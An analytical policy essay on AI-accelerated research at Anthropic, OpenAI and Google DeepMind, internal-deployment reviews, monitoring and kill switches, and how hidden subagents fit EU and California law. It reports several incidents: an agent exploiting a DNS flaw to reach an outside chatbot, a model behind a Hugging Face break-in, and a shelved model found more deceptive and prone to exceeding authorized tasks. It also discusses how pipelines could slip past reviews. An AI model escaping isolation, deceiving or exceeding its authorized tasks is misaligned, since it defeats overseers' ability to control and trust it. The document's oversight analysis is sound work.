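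Anthropic wrote in the public report that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that "we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from one of Anthropic's leading indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

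METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. On that view, the public report was too reassuring about the number that matters most for the threshold.

### METR's assessment of November 2026

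METR published this review alongside a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR also saw forecasts for a future model. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyze data.

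METR's access was unusually deep but limited. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work.

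METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Calculation | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
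| Main estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 times |
| 95 percent confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range under other reasonable analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The last figure is the hardest to reconcile with the conclusion. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The benchmarks are also getting too easy for the best models, and they are a poor measure of performance on work without clear answers.

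METR attributed most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, to AI, but said this judgment was very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. Other factors had probably helped in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, but researchers described "signs of life".

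Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. That reading no longer holds once unreleased internal models are included. A regulator that receives documents only when a company releases a model could therefore miss the acceleration.

Outsiders cannot check the whole case because Anthropic, which could redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could state its main conclusions and say which depended on redacted material.

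These terms were still better than those of an earlier METR review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions.

### Anthropic's statement that it had met the threshold

In the week of METR's report, Anthropic wrote in an S-1, the filing a company makes before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra read METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November, Anthropic amended the S-1 to say it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

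The policy's threshold is met whether Anthropic observes the doubling or only expects it, but the difference matters for judging the August report. If the doubling was already observable, Anthropic may have crossed the threshold in July and told the public too late. The August statement could have been right at the time if the company only came to expect the doubling in the fall. METR's estimate supports the first account, though the lower end of its range is consistent with the second.

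Anthropic announced this because it was selling shares and had to describe its risks to investors. No AI law required the announcement. In California, the same information could have gone into a confidential summary. A company that stayed private, or never wrote such a threshold into its policy, might have told the public nothing.

Crossing the threshold mainly leads to the plans for security, logging and alignment assessments, and to Risk Reports with at least one external reviewer. It does not require Anthropic to stop its research agents from using the model.

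### The reasons for secrecy and early use

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help rivals do the same. But the reason is much stronger for training methods than for estimates of the overall pace of progress, because a competitor couldn't speed up its own research just by learning that progress may have doubled.

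Charnock and colleagues argue that companies can usually publish summaries and give sensitive details to regulators or trusted outside experts. Mowshowitz wanted fewer redactions, but thought them acceptable if the alternative was no report. He also supported the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. METR noted that it could lose access to companies if it criticized redactions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed a law that would put evaluators inside laboratories.

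One argument for early internal use is that it produces evidence. Anthropic used staff reports and automated monitoring from the pilot period in its alignment assessment of Mythos Preview. Early internal versions took some problematic actions, which Anthropic could study before outsiders had the model. It also wanted to learn about the model while developing safeguards for the next generation. Another argument, given in the policy, is that a company that falls behind its competitors has less influence on safety.

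Bodkin and colleagues reply that flaws in automated research arise before any deployment and can pass into the next model, where they are hard to remove and may be impossible to detect. They also doubt that supervisors understand what they approve, and quote an Anthropic employee who described days when "everything breaks and I don't understand why". Delays in noticing faults make these problems worse. The earliest of Anthropic's test incidents went undetected for about three months, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar.

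The pilot period probably exposed faults that tests had missed, but a model with access to the training code could do its most lasting damage during those weeks. A 24-hour review is a weak safeguard against that, although it is more than the state laws specifically require.

### Published results from unreleased models

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, a family of methods meant to withstand quantum computers. The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the results. One paper describes a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers found that the attack does not break the current US standards.

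Two days later Anthropic posted a five-page paper, with Claude as its author, that settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about linear operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) reported that an internal model had found the argument and Anthropic's researchers had confirmed it. Computers checked the proofs in both cases.

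Anyone can now use these published results, but they give no one outside Anthropic access to a model. Under California law, publishing a paper does not make the model available to a third party, so Anthropic has not deployed the model and owes no transparency report. Publication does not place the model on the EU market either.

The EU's rule on output comes closest to applying. A mathematician in Paris who builds on the proof is arguably using an American AI system's output in the EU, which could bring the system under the Act. Anthropic would find it hard to claim the exemption for scientific research if it also used the system to develop products. But as with research reports sent to European staff, using the output in the EU would not bring the model itself under the Act, and the Act would impose few duties for a system that proves theorems.

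Anthropic's own policy does not clearly cover a new attack on cryptography either. Its threshold for automated research includes several fields, but the company currently evaluates only AI research. In an earlier post on the August *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found it odd that the company left cyber risks out of its core threat models. Such an attack would therefore not trigger the policy's planned safeguards by itself.

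The public loses little from this in mathematics, since readers can check a proof without knowing anything about the model that found it. Cryptography is different because a model that can find one attack may find others, and Anthropic decides which of them to publish and when. Outsiders can judge the attack in the paper, but they don't know who else inside the company can use the model, what it is working on now, or whether other agents are directing it.

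## Reviews before internal use at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post on how it handles its most capable models from training to release. The post goes further than Anthropic's summary of its own plans by describing tests that a model must pass before staff start using it. Google DeepMind has promised a review before some large internal deployments. Both promises could cover a model whose only users are other agents, but each leaves ways for such a model to go unreviewed.

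### OpenAI's three stages

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the post, summarizes them in a table:

| Stage | How the model is used | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation, monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it in their work, outside isolation | Alignment, classifiers, monitoring |
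| External deployment | Individuals and organizations get access | Alignment, classifiers, later investigations |

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review covers the model and its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, may check the decision, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight.

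During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models look for ways to escape isolation. OpenAI considers it a major change in risk when staff start using a model, because the model can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure.

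Before that move, OpenAI tests for specific failures, such as getting around a security restriction. It also replays records of past work in Codex to see how the model tends to behave. Other tests measure how easy the model is to monitor. A model is easier to catch cheating if it writes its intention to cheat into its reasoning. OpenAI also adds the same classifiers against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public.

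### Where a research agent falls

OpenAI's second stage combines two things: staff use the model, and they use it outside isolation. With agents, one can happen without the other.

Suppose a researcher asks Codex to fix some training code, and Codex passes part of the job to a new model. A person started the work and the new model can reach the company's systems, so it is in the second stage.

The answer is less clear if the new model gets all its tasks from other agents but can still change the company's code. The model may never reach the second stage if that stage begins when staff use it, but reaches it as soon as it can access the code if the stage begins when the model leaves isolation. The second reading makes more sense because OpenAI's reason for the extra safeguards, that the model's actions now directly affect the company's systems, applies whoever sends the requests.

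A pipeline that runs entirely in isolation avoids the second stage on either reading. The first stage includes using a model as well as training and testing it, and that use can be on a very large scale. OpenAI gives the example of 10,000 agents that it combined to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Isolation works well for mathematics, since others can check a proof once it leaves the sandbox. It is less reassuring for a pipeline that helps build the next model. Even if the agents can't reach other systems, their code, training data and conclusions have to leave the sandbox to be useful. Any flaw the agents introduced into that work could leave with it, and the model that produced the flaw would not have undergone the tests required before staff use.

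Such a pipeline would still have some oversight, because OpenAI says it monitors all use of frontier models in research. But the pipeline would avoid the review, along with the alignment tests and classifiers that the second stage requires.

OpenAI normally requires staff who use Codex to turn on Auto-Review, a second-stage safeguard that looks for risky actions and sends them back to the user. If the user is another agent, a model would decide what to do next unless OpenAI sent these cases to a person.

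### Stopping a model within 35 seconds

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks and stops models across the company's research infrastructure. It is connected to every research job that runs a model, including agents' work during training and evaluation, so it works whether or not a person made the request. It acts on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into their own programs. If Control Room fails, the models stop producing output.

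Output stops within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, but reaching that decision can take much longer. On 20 September 2026, during a training task that involved searching, an agent used a flaw in the training environment's DNS, the system that matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job.

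That was slower than a standard OpenAI had set in August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For its highest-priority alerts, OpenAI expected staff to pause the activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI may have given the September alert a lower priority; if not, it missed its own target. According to the November post, a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

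An automatic stop works well against escapes, which leave a clear signal. A research agent that biased an experiment might never send a message outside the company. OpenAI could stop it just as quickly, but only after a person or another model noticed the problem.

### What counts as deployment in the Preparedness Framework

The three stages add to an older policy that sets safeguards according to what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to both "external deployment" and "large-scale internal deployment", so it uses "deployment" more broadly than the state laws do. It covers significant agents that OpenAI deploys only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier of capability.

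The safeguards depend on the type of ability and on two thresholds, High and Critical. For AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research, they are:

- **High.** The model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what the researchers had in 2024. OpenAI must then protect the model with strong security controls.
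- **Critical.** The model is a superhuman research scientist, or it has cut the time needed for a new generation of models to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

OpenAI defines its High threshold for a model that assists human researchers. In a pipeline where agents assign the work, OpenAI would have to estimate how many engineers it would take to do what the agents were doing.

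The safeguards for a model rated High in self-improvement are also weak for internal use. Security controls mainly protect the model from theft and tampering, and they do little if the model itself is misaligned. A model rated High in cybersecurity, by contrast, requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A research agent that reached High only in self-improvement would not need those safeguards, although it might have more influence on the next model than an agent that was good at hacking.

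*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post from April 2025, welcomed the framework's attention to misalignment during internal deployment. But the post argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because it generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

Another weakness of the time test for Critical is that the faster pace has to last several months before it counts. In OpenAI's example, a generation of progress takes four weeks, so an automated pipeline could produce more than one new generation before the duty to halt began. OpenAI could act sooner if it found that its agents were superhuman researchers, but it would make that judgment itself. The fivefold speed-up is also higher than Anthropic's twofold threshold, though the companies measure progress differently.

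### What changed after the pauses

OpenAI already knew that tests before internal use could miss serious problems. In July 2026, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that an unreleased model trained for long tasks had failed during limited staff use in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

An OpenAI employee quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* said the company had taken down "a well loved system", even though this slowed its own acceleration. This is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes interrupt internal use when a model misbehaves. It also shows that a single review before staff use is not always enough.

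The later pauses mainly affected training and testing:

| Pause | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Frontier models in research clusters, on jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access | Jobs that OpenAI had cleared one by one |
| Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
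| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of the most capable models | Staff use, as far as the description shows |

OpenAI defined the August pause by its plans for deployment, but the model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one it never meant to release. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run. The September pause depended on capability, so a model would not have been exempt just because OpenAI planned to keep it in-house. But OpenAI did not describe either pause as a ban on using existing models to write research code.

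OpenAI made larger changes to its monitoring. Before August, it focused its monitoring on internal deployments and the main reinforcement learning runs, and did not cover every job in which a model used tools. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

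In August, for all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI made monitoring mandatory during reinforcement learning and evaluations that involved tools. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that monitoring increased the compute needed for this work by roughly 20 percent.

That new rule still did not clearly cover research agents, since a Sol-level model that analyzed data for other agents was neither in training nor under evaluation. From 7 August, OpenAI had required monitoring of all tool use, but only for Astra, a more capable model. By November, the company said it monitored all use of frontier models in research and internal deployment, which would include these agents.

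OpenAI also wants written safety arguments earlier in a model's life. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it wrote that structured safety documentation should be required before it continues any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used by aviation and nuclear power companies. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the rules. The goal and early guidelines it has so far do not establish that each run is safe.

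Documentation tied to training would cover a model that OpenAI never planned to release, but not necessarily the agents doing the research. For example, if an older model designed the training run for a new one, the safety case for that run might describe the new model in detail and treat the older one as an ordinary tool.

### Critical capability and the duty to halt

Astra was the first real test of OpenAI's promise to halt development at a Critical threshold. On 7 August OpenAI determined that the model might have Critical hacking abilities. It put the largest planned run on hold and tightened security, but some of Astra's training and evaluation continued. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold and described the safeguards this required.

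OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it had only preliminary evidence in August and had specified safeguards by the time it confirmed the result. But OpenAI also decided when the evidence was strong enough and which safeguards were adequate. A company that kept training during several weeks of uncertainty could make a lot of progress before its duty to halt began.

There is some evidence that oversight by the board's committee works. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that follows OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testifying that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The campaign presents these as delays to releases, so they aren't evidence that the committee has ever delayed the start of internal use.

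OpenAI's promises also have some legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), who assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks, note that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable. A California official could enforce the November reviews more easily if OpenAI included them in the framework that state law requires it to follow, instead of describing them only in a post.

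### The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a separate model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

These reports concern the release and do not establish whether OpenAI also stopped its staff or agents from using the model. The three-stage procedure doesn't establish this either. A model that fails its release review does not move to the third stage, but OpenAI's description includes no rule for returning it from the second stage to the first.

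Such a rule would make sense for these faults because a model that exceeds its authorized tasks could do serious damage with access to source code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI may still need to run the model to study what went wrong, but it could do that in isolation. If a failed release review had no effect on internal use, a model could be withheld from the public and still help build its successor.

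### Google DeepMind's research thresholds

Companies most often promise to test models around release or during training. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives "before deployment, during training, and after deployment" as examples of when companies run evaluations. Google DeepMind added a specific rule on internal use in version 3 of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025. The company revises the framework often, so later wording may differ.

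Version 3 has two thresholds for AI research, which Google DeepMind calls critical capability levels. A model reaches the first when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It reaches the second when it can fully automate the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at roughly the same cost.

A model meets the first threshold only after Google has used it and progress has accelerated. The second depends on what the model can do, so Google could test for it before using the model. Neither threshold requires a human user, and the second would make little sense if people still had to make every request.

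Google DeepMind promised a safety case review before external launches of models that reach its other thresholds. When it announced version 3, it extended this approach to large-scale internal deployments of models that reach the advanced research thresholds. Google's corporate governance bodies must decide whether the safety case shows that the risk has been reduced enough.

Google DeepMind's rule comes closer to covering an automated research pipeline than OpenAI's safeguards for a High self-improvement model do. But it applies only when the model is very capable and the deployment is also large. Google DeepMind did not say how many users, calls or processors make a deployment large, so the rule is vague in much the same way as the word "extensively" in the state laws.

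### AlphaEvolve as a test case

AlphaEvolve, the coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, shows what these thresholds leave out. An engineer gives it a program to improve and a way to score the result. AlphaEvolve then works in a loop:

1. A control program selects earlier solutions and puts them into a prompt.
2. Gemini models propose changes to the code.
3. Automated evaluators run the new versions and score them.
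4. A database keeps promising versions for later rounds.

The engineer sets the goal, but software sends each request to Gemini. This makes the system more like a research agent than a chatbot, even though people decide whether to use the final code.

Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which reduced total training time by 1 percent. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule work in Google's data centers, recovering an average of 0.7 percent of the company's computing resources worldwide. Google had used that method for more than a year before the announcement.

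A 1 percent saving is far from a substantial acceleration of AI progress. AlphaEvolve also worked on problems whose solutions could be scored automatically, and it did not replace a whole research team. On these results, it would have met neither threshold, so even the 2025 rule on internal deployments would not have required a safety case.

That seems reasonable for one agent whose code engineers can inspect. The harder case is a company with many such agents, each below the threshold, that together do much of its research. Their combined effect might trigger the first threshold, but only after progress had accelerated. It might not trigger the second at all if Google tested each model separately and none could automate a whole team.

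The scale of AlphaEvolve's use is also hard to define. A few engineers might run it, while the code it produces affects data centers around the world. Whether that is a small deployment or an enormous one depends on whether we count its users or the computers that run its code. OpenAI's stages have a similar problem, because an agent could write such code in isolation and engineers could then use the code across the company while the model stayed in the research stage.

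### The two procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Google DeepMind, version 3 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a review | A move from research to staff use, or from staff use to release | An external launch or large internal deployment of a model at the relevant threshold |
| Who decides | Leadership, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group and board oversight | Google's corporate governance bodies |
| What the company publishes | Test results and a system card at release, and some incident reports | Safety information with model releases |
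| Can the user be an agent? | Yes, if leaving isolation marks the second stage. Unclear if staff use does | Yes |
| Evidence from practice | Paused staff access to one model in July 2026. The board committee twice requested delays | AlphaEvolve shows internal use, but began before the 2025 rule |

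## Subagents: models called only by other models inside a product

AlphaEvolve is used inside Google, but many commercial products also include models that receive their requests from other software. When a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, the agent may pass part of the job to a second model that the programmer never chose and may not know about. The product is clearly on sale, but it is less clear whether the second model counts as deployed or placed on the market.

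### How a main agent delegates work

Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as "an isolated Claude instance with its own context window", meaning its own limited store of text to work from. Delegation usually works like this:

1. The main agent reaches a side task, such as finding out how a program checks passwords, that would fill its context with text it won't need again.
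2. It writes an instruction and starts a subagent, which has not seen the earlier conversation.
3. The subagent reads files, searches or edits code, using whatever tools it has.
4. It returns only a result, often a summary, and the main agent continues from there.

A person can ask for a subagent, but Claude Code often starts them on its own. According to Anthropic's documentation, the main model can also choose which model a subagent runs on. The built-in search subagent, Explore, normally uses the same model as the main conversation. If that model is Fable, Explore runs on Opus for subscribers but stays on Fable for customers who connect through Amazon's cloud. Most subagents cannot ask the user questions because Claude Code removes the tool for doing so.

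OpenAI has also made delegation more automatic. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* said that Codex started subagents only when users explicitly asked. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Codex could also follow delegation instructions in a project's files, and a ChatGPT setting called Ultra allowed delegation without any request. *The Responses API Multi-Agent Beta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a version for software developers in which one request can start a tree of subagents on OpenAI's servers. The subagents all use the model named in the request, so there is no hidden second model.

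Users can often find out what is happening with subagents, but they have to think to look. Claude Code has a command that lists each running subagent's model, and Codex users can open a subagent's thread and read its work. ChatGPT's web sidebar shows subagents' activity but has no control for stopping an individual subagent.

### SWE-grep and GPT-5.4 mini

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, trained a model called SWE-grep specifically to work as a subagent. Pan, Baronio and colleagues (2025) explained in *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* that Cognition's agents often spent more than 60 percent of their first turn looking for relevant code. SWE-grep takes over that search. It has at most four turns, three to explore and one to answer, and can run eight searches or file reads at once in each turn.

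SWE-grep returns a list of files and line numbers. Cognition preferred this to a summary because a fast model could draw a wrong conclusion and mislead the main model. A list is also easy to score automatically during training.

In Cognition's code editor, Windsurf, SWE-grep started automatically whenever a request required a code search. Cognition's *Fast Context*, the documentation for the newer Devin Desktop, describes the same arrangement. Cognition announced the model by name and let people try the search agent in a public playground, but an ordinary user did not have to select it or know that it existed.

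Cognition also tested SWE-grep with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the main model. The pair completed as many difficult coding tasks as Sonnet did without the subagent, in significantly less time. Models from two companies could therefore work on a single customer request.

A larger example is GPT-5.4 mini, from 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* explains that GPT-5.4 can plan a job in Codex and make the final judgment while GPT-5.4 mini subagents search the code or review large files. GPT-5.4 mini scored 54.4 percent on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, close to GPT-5.4's 57.7 percent. OpenAI also sells direct access to GPT-5.4 mini and offers it in ChatGPT, so it is clearly available to customers.

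The hard legal case is a model as capable as GPT-5.4 mini that customers can reach only through another model, as Windsurf users reached SWE-grep. A laboratory might build such a model because it is cheap to run, or because it is reliable only when a stronger model checks its work.

### When the EU AI Act covers a hidden subagent

Recital 97 covers a provider's own general-purpose model inside a product it sells, whether or not customers know about the model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also assign responsibility when one company supplies the model and another builds the product. The supplier is normally the provider of the model. If it supplied the model outside the EU and clearly ruled out its use in the EU, the company that brings the product to the EU becomes the provider instead.

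A specialized model can fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's rough test, a model is general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 computing operations, which is typical for a model with about a billion parameters, and it can generate language, including code, or turn text into images or video. However, the guidelines exclude a speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations if it can do only a narrow set of tasks. They also count an unusually versatile model as general-purpose even if its training compute was below the threshold.

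In its announcement, Cognition did not disclose how much computation it used to train SWE-grep or which model it started from. If SWE-grep can only search code, it resembles the transcription model and probably falls outside the rules. But the test depends on what the model can do competently, not on what the product lets it do. In its product, Cognition restricts SWE-grep to a few search and reading tools, but a language model trained to search code may still be able to write programs or answer chemistry questions if instructed differently. To show that the model itself was narrow, the company would have to test it outside the product.

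If Cognition adapted another company's general-purpose model, it would normally become the provider of the result only if the adaptation used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. When a company can't find out or estimate that figure, the guidelines set the threshold at about 3 × 10^22 operations for a model without systemic risk. The Commission expects few adaptations to be that large at present. A product company can therefore change a model's behavior considerably without taking on a provider's duties for it.

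A frontier laboratory would find it harder to use the exception for narrow models. The Commission counts all versions from one large pre-training run as a single model, so the laboratory would have the same duties for a search variant as for the model with systemic risk it came from. The Commission adopted this broad approach because it is difficult to separate one version from the next, so the laboratory would have a weak argument that the variant on its own no longer meets the definition of a general-purpose model. A small model from its own training run is much more likely to fall outside the rules.

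Whether a subagent is general-purpose affects what regulators and the public can learn about it. The provider of a general-purpose model covered by the EU AI Act must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and publish a summary of the training data, even if no customer can select the model. If the subagent is not general-purpose, these duties don't apply, though the Act still covers the product as an AI system.

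### Whether the customer has access under state law

The state laws treat a frontier model as deployed once a third party can use it. They do not require the customer to choose the model, address it directly or know its name. In an ordinary chatbot, the company's software adds instructions to the customer's message and filters the reply. If such a layer made the model unavailable to the customer, hardly any commercial chatbot model would count as deployed. A main agent that calls a subagent is another layer, although it writes its own instructions to the subagent.

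Treating a subagent as deployed is the better reading, though not the only possible one, because the subagent works on the customer's task, often with the customer's files. The developer could object that only its main agent uses the hidden model, and that customers receive results, not access. This objection has some force, since a company that uses a model to screen messages for abuse doesn't make that model available to the people it screens, even though the model reads everything they write. But the screening model does the developer's work, not the customer's. It becomes hard to dispute that a subagent's model is deployed once customers can assign the model to a subagent themselves, as Claude Code allows with several Claude models.

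If the developer's reading prevailed, the public would get no transparency report. A large developer might have to treat the model as internally used and include it in confidential summaries, but it could also argue that serving paying customers is not "internal" use.

The classification also affects which company promises apply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's framework under California law, applies its risk assessments to covered models deployed externally. It extends them to internal deployment only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight.

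Specialization may also be a stronger argument in the United States. California's rules cover only foundation models, which must be trained on broad data, adaptable to many tasks and "designed for generality of output", according to the definition published by Counsel Stack. That last condition concerns a model's design, whereas the EU test depends mainly on its ability. A developer that fine-tuned a frontier model for code search could argue that it designed the new version for a single kind of output. However, the law adds the original training to a modified model's computing total, which suggests that lawmakers expected modified versions to stay covered.

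### When a variant needs its own report

Under *California SB 53* (2025), a deployed variant needs its own transparency report only if it is a new or "substantially modified" frontier model. A large developer must explain in its public framework how it decides whether a change is substantial. Smaller frontier developers must make the same decision but don't have to publish their criteria.

For a subagent that counts as deployed, the result depends on both its training and how much it has changed:

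| Subagent | Above 10^26 operations? | Own report? |
|---|---|---|
| Small model trained separately | No | No |
| Frontier model with minor changes | Yes | No |
| Frontier model with substantial changes | Yes | Yes |

Companies mostly want subagents to be fast and cheap, so many probably belong in the first row. A small model might differ greatly from the main model and still need no report, because it is not a frontier model.

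Training that gives a variant new abilities or weakens its refusals should count as a substantial change. A developer might weaken refusals because it assumes the main agent will already have rejected dangerous requests, but this would be risky if the variant later received requests from elsewhere. Giving a subagent new tools changes the system but not the model, so it would not clearly require a report, although it could increase the risk more than many kinds of fine-tuning.

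### System cards for variants and teams

Laboratories publish safety information about variants. OpenAI released a system card with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex and covered the safeguards for GPT-5.4 mini and nano in an addendum to a system card. Anthropic has supported a general rule that developers update system cards when they substantially modify a model. Cognition's announcement of SWE-grep has detailed results on speed and accuracy but no safety assessment, and it mentions safety only as one reason for restricting the model's tools.

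A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is also relevant to subagents. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for models that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said the model had not shown such autonomy but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

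Testing each model's autonomy separately is less informative when models work in teams. SWE-grep stops after four turns, but a main agent can call it again whenever it needs another search. A team could work for days even if most of the models in it could not alone. A developer that judged each model separately might conclude that none needed extra safeguards and overlook what they could do together.

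OpenAI's governance framework partly addresses this by treating a single test of a model's abilities as a lower bound. It does so because better scaffolding, the software that connects a model to tools and other models, adds uncertainty. This is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't replace testing the team of models that customers will use.

California law does not specifically require such a test. Large developers must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks "from the frontier model", but those assessments need not cover particular combinations of models. The law's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. When several models each do a small part of a harmful task, a developer could argue that none of its models contributed materially.

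Oversight is weakest when the models come from different companies. Anthropic can assess Sonnet 4.5 but not every subagent that customers might connect to it. Cognition knew which models it had paired, but California would require a transparency report from it only if it was itself a frontier developer. Cognition's published tests of the pair measured task completion and time.

### Customers' own agents

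A customer's agent can also call a model through a paid interface without being part of the developer's product. The developer has still deployed the model, because the legal user is the person or company behind the agent. However, having an agent make the calls changes how well some of the duties work.

The intended uses and restrictions listed in a transparency report can help a person choose a model, but they have less influence when an agent makes the choice. An agent that selects models mid-task may never read the report, and its owner may have read only the main model's report. For example, OpenAI recommends GPT-5.4 nano for sorting and extracting data and for simple coding subtasks, but that advice does not stop an agent from sending the model a difficult medical question.

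Developers may also hear less about problems. OpenAI lists support tickets and reporting forms among the ways it detects safety incidents. A person might complain about an alarming answer, but an agent might just try again. If that agent is a subagent, the answer may not appear in the summary it sends to the main agent.

Human approval is another safeguard that changes. In an interactive Codex session, a subagent's request for permission can appear on the user's screen, labeled with the thread it came from. In an unattended run, any action that needs new approval fails, and Codex reports the error to the parent workflow. This default is safe, but a person may not learn what the subagent tried to do unless they check the record.

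Safeguards built into the model or its interface, such as refusals and classifiers, do not depend on anyone reading a notice, so developers whose customers mostly use agents should rely on them more than on written restrictions. In the EU, the documentation that providers must give companies building on their models is still useful, because engineers can read it when they design the agent.

### Whether testing the whole product is enough

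There is a good practical argument for assessing only the finished product. A model that returns line numbers can do little by itself, and its mistakes matter mainly because of what the main agent does next. Cognition found that giving the main agent irrelevant code did more harm than leaving some relevant code out, because the agent could usually find the missing code with a few more searches. That finding depends on how the two models work together. Writing a separate safety report for every small component would also take time from testing the combinations customers use.

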